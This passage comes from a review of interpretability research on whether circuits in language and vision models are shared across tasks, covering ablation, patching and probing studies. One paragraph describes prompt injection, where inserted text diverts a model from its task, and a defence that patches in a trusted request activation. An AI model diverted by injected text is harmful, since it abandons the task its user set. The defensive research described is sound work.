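Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 are in both, an overlap of 78%. Two random sets of $K$ heads out of $N$ share $K^2/N$ on average (*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, 2026), so circuits of 28 and 29 heads out of 384 would share about two by chance. The overlap also depends on the tasks. Only 3 of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit were in the IOI circuit.

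### Activating the missing part

GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although its answer was always one of the three colours listed. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours instead, along with a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever word it attends to and had helped with IOI.

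Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, and a head that lowers the logits of wrong answers is bound to help. The inhibition heads provide better evidence, because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours (by 8.7 percentage points on average) and slightly more to the right one, as expected from the IOI circuit. The connection between the inhibition and mover heads therefore works in both tasks, even though the model uses it poorly in the colour task.

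The overlap may not hold in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Half of the IOI heads in GPT-2 XL still behaved as mover or negative mover heads in the colour task, so the roles may be more consistent across tasks than the heads that perform them.

### Shared stages and shared heads

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) looked for stages shared across tasks instead of shared heads. They studied 15 retrieval tasks in 18 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a context, such as a story, and a request, such as a question about where the story takes place. Variengien and Winsor copied the residual stream at the last token from one prompt's run into another's, one layer at a time.

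Suppose the first prompt asks for the city in a story about Alice in London, and the second asks for the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. Copying from the first run into the second would have these effects in Pythia-2.8B:

| Layer copied | Answer | What the last token seems to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Bob | Not yet the request |
| 15–16 | Paris | The request, but not the answer |
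| After 27 | London | The answer |

The middle row matters most because there the model applied the first prompt's request to the second prompt's story. It did this as accurately as it normally answers questions. The researchers tested 106 combinations of model and task, all with models that could already do the task fairly well, and found the same pattern in 98. The pattern also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other.

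The order of the stages is expected, because a model has to determine what to look for before it can find it. It is more surprising that the stages separate so cleanly and occur at similar layers for most tasks. The heads that perform the retrieval vary much more, so two tasks can share a stage but use different components for it. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, some heads retrieve the city only if it is a particular one, such as Cusco.

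Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found a mechanism that uses the same heads in several tasks. They gave models sums whose answers were one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and then asked for 3 + 3. After 16 such examples, Gemma-2 9B followed the pattern (here, by answering 7) 86% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the same heads' outputs on a prompt with ordinary sums. Accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%, and the model went back to adding correctly. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

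Each head seems to contribute part of the shift. For example, one favours the number directly above the ordinary answer, and another favours all the larger digits.

Replacing the outputs of the same six heads also reduced accuracy on four other tasks: adding two to each sum, choosing the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice question, shifting letters along the alphabet, and adding in base 8. Accuracy did not fall to zero on the multiple-choice and alphabet tasks, so other components must contribute there.

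The mechanism worked only partly for base-8 addition, in which 13 + 35 is 50, not 48. The model could sometimes turn an ordinary sum into a base-8 one by shifting its digits, but it rarely did so when it should have. When both digits had to change, as in this example, it changed both only 16% of the time. All of these tasks involve a shift, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism extends to every kind of function.

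The same heads can also matter for both symbols and ordinary language. Li and colleagues, who had varied the numbers of Bs and Cs in an earlier experiment, used only such symbols and a yes-or-no answer to choose eight heads in Pythia-410M. They then gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more reports supported one state than the other. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8.

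This is good evidence that the heads matter in both settings, but they might help compare quantities or help answer any yes-or-no question. Choosing between these explanations requires a test on an unrelated task.

### Ablating another task's circuit

Li and Subramani (2026) ran such tests in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks, most of which have little in common. The tasks were two-digit addition, logical expressions and four tasks from MIB (IOI, the colour questions, and the easy and hard science questions). The five models were Qwen3 4B and two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

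For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a control set $R$. The control is a random selection from outside the circuit, with the same number of units and the same mix of attention heads and MLP blocks:

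$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(R)-\text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\emptyset)}$$

Here $\text{acc}(X)$ is the accuracy after ablating the set $X$. If the full model is right 90% of the time, and accuracy falls to 80% after ablating the control and to 35% after ablating the circuit, then necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5.

The third measure, the specificity gap, needs the other tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points that task $A$ loses when the researcher ablates task $B$'s circuit. With six tasks, the gap for $A$ is

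$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

Ablating a task's own circuit might lower performance on that task by 55 points, while ablating other tasks' circuits lowers it by 54 points on average. In that case, the task's own circuit may be necessary for the task, but only about as necessary as the other circuits.

Li and Subramani measured circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and circuits made of MLP neurons:

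| Units | Search method | Median reuse (%) | Mean necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Components | RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Component circuits recur from example to example but are hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but they cover only a small part of what matters on any one example. The pattern was the same when ablation replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

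The choice of search method also affected the component circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Overlap between circuits for different tasks may therefore reflect which components a search method tends to select, as well as what the tasks have in common.

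### How much the gap of 0.7 points proves

The necessity scores for the EAP-IG circuits are hard to interpret because the circuits contain so many MLP blocks. The addition circuit includes all 28 in Llama 3.2 3B and 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks would ruin almost any task, and if two ablations both reduce accuracy to the floor, the difference between them must be close to zero. Circuits this large also leave too few MLP blocks outside them for an exactly matched control.

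Li and Subramani ran a further experiment that avoids some of this problem. For each pair of tasks, they took only the components that appear in every example's circuit, and separated those shared by both tasks from those exclusive to one. If the shared components were masking a task-specific part, ablating the exclusive components should mainly damage their own task. This happened only for addition, where the ablation removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components damaged other tasks about as much as their own, or more. Removing too much at once therefore does not fully explain the low specificity.

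A model may solve different examples the same way even if it reuses few neurons across them. In IOI, the names change while the sentence template stays the same, so the units that represent a particular name should also change. An experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse-autoencoder features supports this explanation. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features for each example made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. The recurring features probably represent the template, while the features that select the name vary with the name.

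### Why overlap does not show a shared algorithm

Researchers have often taken shared components as evidence that two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component may be shared because every task needs it. A component can also appear in both circuits while doing something different in each task.

Suppose an MLP block receives the number of squares $a$, the number of rectangles $b$ and a signal $t$. The signal is 0 if the question is how many shapes there are, and 1 if it is how many more squares there are than rectangles. The block adds the outputs of two neurons:

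$$n_1=\max(0,\;a+b-100t),\qquad n_2=\max(0,\;a-b-100(1-t))$$

For five squares and two rectangles, the block outputs 7 + 0 = 7 for the first question and 0 + 3 = 3 for the second. One task uses addition and the other uses subtraction, but the measures depend on the unit:

| Unit | Overlap between the two circuits | Effect of ablating one task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole block | 1 | Both tasks fail |
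| Neuron | 0 | Only that task fails |

A researcher who looked only at the block would find identical circuits and might conclude that the network uses the same method for both questions.

Two circuits can also perform the same operation without sharing any neurons, so someone comparing only their neurons could wrongly conclude that the operations differ. For example, the network might have two copies of the adding neuron, one for images of squares and one for images of circles.

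In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) found that an attention head's effects can change with the question. Each of their prompts states which of three links exist: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction asks whether there is a path from A to C through B, and another asks whether A links directly to C. They changed one head's output slightly and measured the response in later components. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the first question to the second more than doubled one head's influence on a particular later head but reduced its influence on the later residual stream.

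In another experiment, the written instruction always asked about the first link, but adding a vector to early activations made the model read the second link instead. The same heads then responded to a different link. One could still describe both behaviours as a single operation, looking up whichever link the task calls for, so the result does not prove that the heads switched algorithms.

The change between tasks in how one head affects another was also much clearer in Gemma-2-9B than in Qwen3-14B. Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response from an earlier head's output, using either the current task's formula or the average of both tasks' formulas. Compared with the average, the current task's formula reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B.

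Overlap is more informative when combined with evidence about what the shared heads do. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* counts a head as shared only if it also writes in a similar direction in both tasks, and assesses the shared heads' effect on behaviour separately. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head reused by several tasks often produces different outputs for each, which is a reason for such checks.

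### Shared components as general machinery

Li and Subramani also suggest that low specificity is a failure only if one expects each task to have its own circuit. Models may instead learn general operations, such as finding a relevant word and copying it, and combine them in new situations. The shared components would then be worth studying because they would help explain how models generalise.

Li and Subramani's evidence for this is preliminary. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and 3 attention heads. One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, which researchers often take as a sign that a head is doing nothing. Another attends to digits in addition, names in IOI and the values "true" and "false" in logical expressions. This is consistent with a general role in finding the relevant words, but attention patterns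 alone don't show what a head does with those words. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks.

A search can also miss general mechanisms because it returns different heads for different tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies models' tendency to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. Searches using different kinds of relations between words found different sets of heads, but the heads common to these sets also worked on other kinds of relations.

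### Adding months as if they were numbers

Swapping activations between tasks tests more directly whether they share an operation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild* for questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Llama-3.1-8B seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 into February. It does not seem to move around a circle, although models often represent months and weekdays in one.

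DAS, a method that learns which directions in an activation carry a variable, showed that the model combines the two inputs at layer 18 in all the tasks tested. Copying the result from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

In the other direction, copying layer 18's activations from September answers made the model output 9 or 21, depending on the original sum. Both numbers correspond to September, because 21 is 12 + 9, so layer 18 held more than the month. Over 60% of the swaps in this direction produced the predicted number, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

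Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition at layer 18 to 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. The 16 neurons that stood out for months and the 15 for weekdays were all among these 28. In this case the overlap does reflect a shared operation, but the evidence for that comes from the swaps. The finding comes from a single model, and the researchers did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

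Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, report little overlap between circuits for similar tasks. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to move one or two steps forwards or backwards through a cycle. Seven kinds of cycle passed their initial tests: weekdays, months, clock positions, letters, digits, musical notes and the columns of a chessboard. For each, they searched one layer for a small set of neurons that could preserve most of the model's preference for the right answer. The median overlap between these circuits was 0.122.

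They then tested whether one circuit's activations could help with another task. For example, they ran a question about months, set the neurons in the weekday circuit to zero, and then gave those neurons their values from a weekday question. They measured the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. They scored restoration as in activation patching, with the ablated run in place of the corrupted one, so a score of 1 means the weekday activations fully restored the margin.

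Across 42 pairs of tasks, restoration was 0.651 higher when the source question, such as one about weekdays, required the same step as the target question. For example, activations from a question about moving two days forward helped more with a question about moving two months forward than activations from a question about moving two days back. The transferred activations must therefore carry some information about the size or direction of the step.

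Desai and Pendharkar also tried activations from the opposite side of the cycle and random sets of neurons. Against the average of these two controls and the wrong step, the advantage of the matching activations was only 0.252. If both figures cover the same comparisons, the matching activations outperformed the other two controls by only about 0.05 on average, and most of the 0.651 would come from the harm done by a wrong step. The result supports a shared representation of the step more than a special role for the neurons that the search selected.

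The low overlap may also exaggerate how separate the circuits are. The researchers included an example only if zeroing the first task's neurons lowered the margin on the second by at least 0.05. In these examples, the second task was therefore already using some of those neurons, either the few that both circuits share or others missing from its own circuit. The searches may have picked different neurons from a common pool, as repeated searches did in the study of rare and common words. Only three of the seven circuits met the researchers' standard on new prompts, which is another reason not to treat each circuit as a complete list of the neurons its task uses.

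This would reduce the apparent conflict with Feucht and colleagues, who selected neurons whose output weights point towards the result of the addition. That method should find all the neurons that contribute strongly, whereas Desai and Pendharkar looked for a small set that was sufficient. But the two studies also used different models, so Qwen may really divide the computation differently from Llama.

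### Side effects of editing a circuit

Editing a model through a circuit works best if the circuit is specific to one task, because the edit should then leave other behaviours alone. Li and Subramani's results suggest that whole attention heads and MLP blocks are poor targets. Neurons are better, but changing one task's neuron circuit can still harm other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's neuron circuit removed 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these tasks.

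In the months study, two of the 28 neurons help Llama distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues ablated only those two, the model became more likely to answer questions about months with a neighbouring month. Editing these neurons to change how the model adds numbers could therefore also change its answers about dates. Checks after such an edit need to include tasks that might use the same operation, because testing a few unrelated facts would not reveal this side effect.

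These experiments probably overstate the side effects of more careful edits, because ablation removes everything a component does. ROME, for example, changes one weight matrix mainly for inputs that resemble the chosen subject. Two tasks may use different directions within the same matrix, so editing the direction one task uses could leave the other task unaffected. Li and Subramani accept that their results apply less directly to methods that change directions in the activations. Low specificity shows that an edit could have side effects, but measuring them requires testing the edited model.

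A shared stage can also make an intervention more useful. Variengien and Winsor used one to protect a model from prompt injection, in which text inserted into a prompt diverts the model from its task. They took the middle-layer activation that holds the request in a trusted prompt and copied it into prompts containing such text. This raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%. The method requires knowing which request the model should follow, but not the right answer. They tested it only on questions about the city in a story.

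## Image tasks other than counting

Most of the methods described so far come from research on text. A method may work on images even if a network processes them with different components or steps than it uses for text, so a successful experiment on images doesn't show that the network uses the same mechanism for both.

A search method that finds circuits in language models may not work as well in vision models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) searched two vision transformers for a separate circuit for each class of ImageNet photograph. EAP, a gradient-based search that had recovered several known circuits in language models, preserved classification accuracy little better than random pruning. EAP-IG did better, and a new method called Vi-CD found circuits about ten times smaller than EAP-IG's at similar accuracy. In ViT-B, Vi-CD kept fewer than 10% of the connections and almost all of the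 accuracy. Tests of these circuits also need images from other classes, because a circuit that gave the same answer for every image would be right on every image of that class.

### Making pairs of images for patching

In text, replacing "Mary" with "John" changes one token and leaves the others in place. Replacing a puppy with a goat in an image changes many patches, and the two animals don't cover the same ones, so a patch may show an ear in one image and grass in the other. Copying that patch's activation from one image to the other would then transfer more than the kind of animal. Huang and Chang avoided this problem by drawing shapes that fill whole patches.

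The two images must also produce the same number of tokens. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) ensures this by having three vision-language models process each image as a single view. Its image pairs differ only in the direction of one object from another.

Another difficulty is that models receive visual information in different ways. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed a separate adapter for each of four model families. In some, the image vectors join the sequence of text tokens, while Llama-3.2-Vision has dedicated attention layers for the image. The study adds enough random noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time.

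Adding noise is convenient because it needs no matching image. But it disrupts all the information in the image, so the results can't show whether a component carries an object's identity, colour or position. It also creates inputs unlike those in training, which distorted Zhang and Nanda's results for text.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, compared noise with pairs of images that differ in one meaningful feature, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. The model had to choose between two possible answers. The researchers copied activations from the puppy run into the goat run at prompt tokens, such as "puppy", instead of at image patches. The prompt is the same in both runs, so these positions always correspond, but patching them doesn't show which parts of the image matter.

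The choice of corruption changed which layers seemed important in two vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only the last MLP layer seemed important when the corruption was noise, but the early and middle MLP layers seemed important when it used image pairs.

Golovanevsky and colleagues trust the image pairs more, partly because earlier studies of language models had found the middle layers important. That argument is weak because it assumes questions about images rely on the same layers. Their check with generated images is more useful. They had an image generator change one part of a photograph, for example replacing the sand under a sitting man with a chair. The results were very similar to those from pairs of separate photographs, whose backgrounds can differ, so background differences probably don't explain the pattern. *V-SEAM* (2025) also edits images for patching, changing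 an object, an attribute or a relation.

Patching found influential attention heads in both BLIP and LLaVA, but their roles seemed to differ. One BLIP head attends from a word to the matching part of the image, and another attends away from it. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both text and images mainly reduce attention to a few patches that otherwise attract a lot of it. The evidence for this difference is limited because the researchers inferred the roles from attention patterns.

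### Judging whether two objects are the same

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) studied how vision transformers compare objects. The simpler task shows two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the network must answer "same" only if both shape and colour match. The harder task shows two pairs of objects, and the network must decide whether the pairs have the same relation, so two mismatched pairs also count as "same".

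Most of Lepori and colleagues' results come from CLIP ViT-B/16, a pretrained 12-layer network that they fine-tuned on these tasks. They drew each object inside exactly four patches. In the first half of the network, which they call the perceptual stage, an object's tokens mostly attend to one another. Around layer 6, the relational stage begins, and attention shifts to the other object and then to the background. On the harder task, attention within each pair peaks before attention between the pairs.

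To test this account, the researchers used DAS to find directions that carry colour and shape. For example, when two objects in an image differed only in colour, they replaced the network's colour information for one object with information from another image so that the colours matched. In the early layers, this could change the answer to "same" without disturbing the shape information. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps worked no better than chance. The network therefore seems to represent colour and shape separately at first and to stop relying on these representations once it has compared the objects.

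They also tested whether the comparison works for colours and shapes that were not in the network's training data. They inserted the same artificial vector into both objects' colour directions and checked whether the network treated the colours as equal. Sums of two real representations worked best, blends worked less well, and random vectors never worked. The successes are evidence that the network did not simply memorise the training objects. The failure with random vectors is harder to interpret, because such unusual values may disrupt the network.

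On the harder task, a linear probe distinguished matching from non-matching pairs of objects almost perfectly from about layer 5 onwards. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair's representation at layer 5 reliably made the network treat the pair as a mismatch, but adding it in deeper layers did not. Adding the direction for the relation the pair already had did very little. The probe results alone would have given no reason to prefer layer 5 to a later layer.

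Lepori and colleagues then trained networks from scratch with additional objectives that encouraged one or both stages:

| Added objective | Test accuracy, two objects (%) | Test accuracy, two pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 50.1 |
| Represent colour and shape separately | 94.6 | 54.4 |
| Attend within objects, then between them | 93.9 | 50.1 |
| Both | – | 94.1 |

On the harder task, neither objective was enough alone. Even with both, accuracy fell to 77.4% on new combinations of colour and shape. These experiments show that the stages can help a network learn the task, but not that every network needs or develops them. DINOv2, another pretrained network, showed the same stages as CLIP, but the older DINO did not show them on the harder task.

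Later work has applied causal tests to spatial relations in vision-language models. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* combines patching and ablation with an intervention that improves the models' answers about direction. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study that uses activation swaps to separate the vision encoder's contribution to spatial reasoning from the language model's. These studies extend the methods to new tasks but do not replicate the two stages.

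### The same task in text and in images

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, compared mechanisms more directly by giving vision-language models matched versions of five tasks. Gemma 3 12B, one of their three models, did better on the text version of every task:

| Task | Text version | Image version | Accuracy, text (%) | Accuracy, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
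| Counting | List of objects | Picture of the objects | 89.3 | 73.4 |
| Arithmetic | Typed calculation | Picture of the calculation | 99.0 | 87.5 |
| Colour at a position | Description of four objects | Picture of the scene | 76.1 | 46.0 |
| Factual recall | Name of a person or landmark | Photograph | 80.7 | 66.5 |
| Sentiment | Description of a scene | Picture of the scene | 98.7 | 92.6 |

Across all three models, text gave higher accuracy in 13 of 15 cases. The exceptions were counting and colour at a position in Pixtral 12B.

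For each version, Nikankin and colleagues estimated the patching effects of attention heads and MLP neurons at each position, using the same kind of averaged gradients as EAP-IG. They then took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8. They divided the components of each circuit into three groups, which process the data (the image or its text equivalent), the question and the last token respectively.

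They adjusted the Jaccard overlap $J$ between text and image circuits for the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes:

$$J_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{J-J_{\text{random}}}{1-J_{\text{random}}}$$

This measure is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical circuits. It averaged close to 0 for the data components, 0.12 for the question and 0.38 for the last token. The low figure for the question is the most surprising, because the question is worded almost identically in both versions.

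These figures probably exaggerate how different the mechanisms are, because in earlier experiments on copying, even repeated searches on the same kind of text could give circuits with an overlap below 0.4. Nikankin and colleagues compared their results with random circuits, but not with repeated searches within text or within images.

They also tested whether parts of the circuits are interchangeable. For example, they replaced the question components in a text circuit with those from the matching image circuit, ablated everything outside this mixed circuit, and ran it on text prompts. Faithfulness stayed high, both in this test and when they swapped the components at the last token. When they swapped the data components, faithfulness fell to the level seen with random components, even though they kept the swapped components active at every data position.

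Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models process text and image data differently but handle the question and produce the answer in functionally equivalent ways. The swaps support the slightly weaker claim that either set of components for the later steps is sufficient when the rest of the circuit is present. Two sets could pass this test while doing different computations. Still, the result is better evidence of shared function than overlap between the components would be, and it suggests that text and image tasks share part of the mechanism even when the search selects different components.

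### Moving late image activations to earlier layers

Image activations became more similar to the matching text activations in later layers. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this happened too late, after other tokens had already received the information from the image. They ran the model once, saved the image tokens' activations from later layers, and inserted them into earlier layers in a second run. This method, called back-patching, requires no training.

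It raised accuracy on the image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text. It also helped on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs:

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 65.0 | 68.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7 | 70.3 |

Pixtral's accuracy on sentiment rose by 17.8 points, about a quarter of the total gain over the 15 combinations of model and task. Without it, the average gain on the matched tasks would be about 3.7 points.

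The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best one for each model and task. In a model with 28 layers, their search covers 195 pairs of source and destination layers, with up to three window sizes for each pair. Choosing the setting on some questions and measuring the gain on others would show how much of it remains.

Back-patching might help just by giving the model more layers of processing, so it was also tested on the text versions of the tasks. It helped more on images than on text in about 79% of cases. This supports the paper's explanation, but text often had less room to improve. Qwen2-VL already answered 99.2% of the text arithmetic questions correctly, so no intervention could have added more than 0.8 percentage points.

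Researchers also disagree about the layer at which image and text activations become similar. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) argues that this happens much earlier, from the first layer. The results may differ partly because the studies measure similarity differently. The newer study subtracts the average activation for a plain grey image before comparing an image patch with a concept expressed in text, whereas Nikankin and colleagues compared the activations directly. If all image activations share a large component that text activations lack, the direct comparison could show low similarity even when an image and a text represent the same concept. Back-patching might still help in that case, but the explanation for why it helps would have to change.

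### Misleading probes in multimodal models

Zhang and colleagues also compared probes with interventions in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that can both interpret and generate images. All the test problems were in text, so the results don't show how the models handle images. In one group of problems, the models had to determine whether a series of movements would lead back to the starting point. In another, they had to find the value of a logical expression.

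In Chameleon-7B, a probe on the full activation distinguished navigation problems from logic problems perfectly in all 32 layers. The two kinds of problem use different words, so this is weak evidence of where the model solves them. The researchers then removed the direction that separates image tokens from text tokens, one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 had the largest effect, lowering accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raising accuracy on logic by 5.6. Removing it at any one of layers 0 to 4 lowered navigation accuracy by at most 6 points.

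Restricting the probe to this direction helped only partly. The probe scored 100% at layer 5, but it also averaged 98% in layers 7 to 15 and 94% in layers 0 to 6, so the results did not single out layer 5.

The intervention at layer 5 reduced navigation accuracy from 42.0% to 14.4%. Both figures are below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers, and the drop may not reflect a loss of spatial reasoning.

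BAGEL uses separate image representations for understanding and generation. For the understanding representation, a probe on the direction that separates images from text was most accurate in layers 25 to 27, at 70% to 74%. But partly removing this direction from layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm performance on spatial problems. Removing 16 directions harmed performance generally, lowering accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial problems and 32.3 points on control problems.

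Partly removing the corresponding direction for image generation, in the same layers and at the same strength, did harm performance on spatial problems 16.8 points more than the controls. The probe may have identified relevant layers but the wrong direction here. A researcher who tested only the readable direction could have dismissed those layers too soon.

Probing only navigation problems removes the difference in vocabulary between tasks, but it doesn't show where a model does the computation. When Zhang and colleagues decoded whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start, the first layer gave the best result in eight of ten models. These models are unlikely to work out the whole route in their first layer.

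### From images to tables

In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures developed for networks that process images also work for tables of data. A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a few numbers, here ten, each with a range of likely values, and then reconstructs the input from them. The researchers trained five versions of this network on four tables and on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes.

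One measure, causal effect strength, is how much the reconstruction changes when one of the ten numbers is changed. The original method used a fixed range from −3 to 3. If a number's standard deviation is only 0.1, that range reaches 30 standard deviations in each direction. The measure would overstate the effect about tenfold, assuming that the reconstruction responds linearly. Roy and colleagues instead adjust the range to each number's normal variation.

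They found a large difference between images and tables in the β-VAE, a version that more strongly penalises storing information in the ten numbers. The ratios below compare it with a standard network on the same data:

| Data | Causal effect strength, relative to standard | Reconstruction error, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.004 | 1.99 |
| Credit Default | 0.54 | 2.13 |
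| Bank Marketing | 0.22 | 2.66 |
| Wine Quality | 0.32 | 2.40 |
| dSprites | 0.79 | 1.06 |

Tests on dSprites alone would not have predicted the near-total loss of causal effect on the income data. But across all 75 trained networks, the measure of causal effect had a correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error. The low scores may therefore mostly show that the β-VAE failed to learn the tables, not that it learned a different circuit.

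The evidence for differently organised circuits is weaker. Modularity measures how far each of the ten numbers responds to a single group of input features. According to the study's abstract, modularity was about 50% lower for tables than for images, but the reported averages are 0.092 and 0.125, a difference of about 26%. Across all the networks, meaningful groups of features scored 0.099 and random groups scored 0.080, so the measure captures only a little of the structure the researchers had in mind.

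Another measure, which estimates how much of an input's effect passes through each layer, failed on both kinds of data because it was close to 1 at every layer. The layers form a single chain, so holding any one of them fixed blocked almost the whole effect. The failure comes from the network's architecture, not the use of tables.

The comparison also uses only one set of images, in which shape, size and position vary independently. Columns in real tables are often correlated, as education and occupation are. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations could explain part of the difference in modularity. Testing images with correlated features would show how large that part is.
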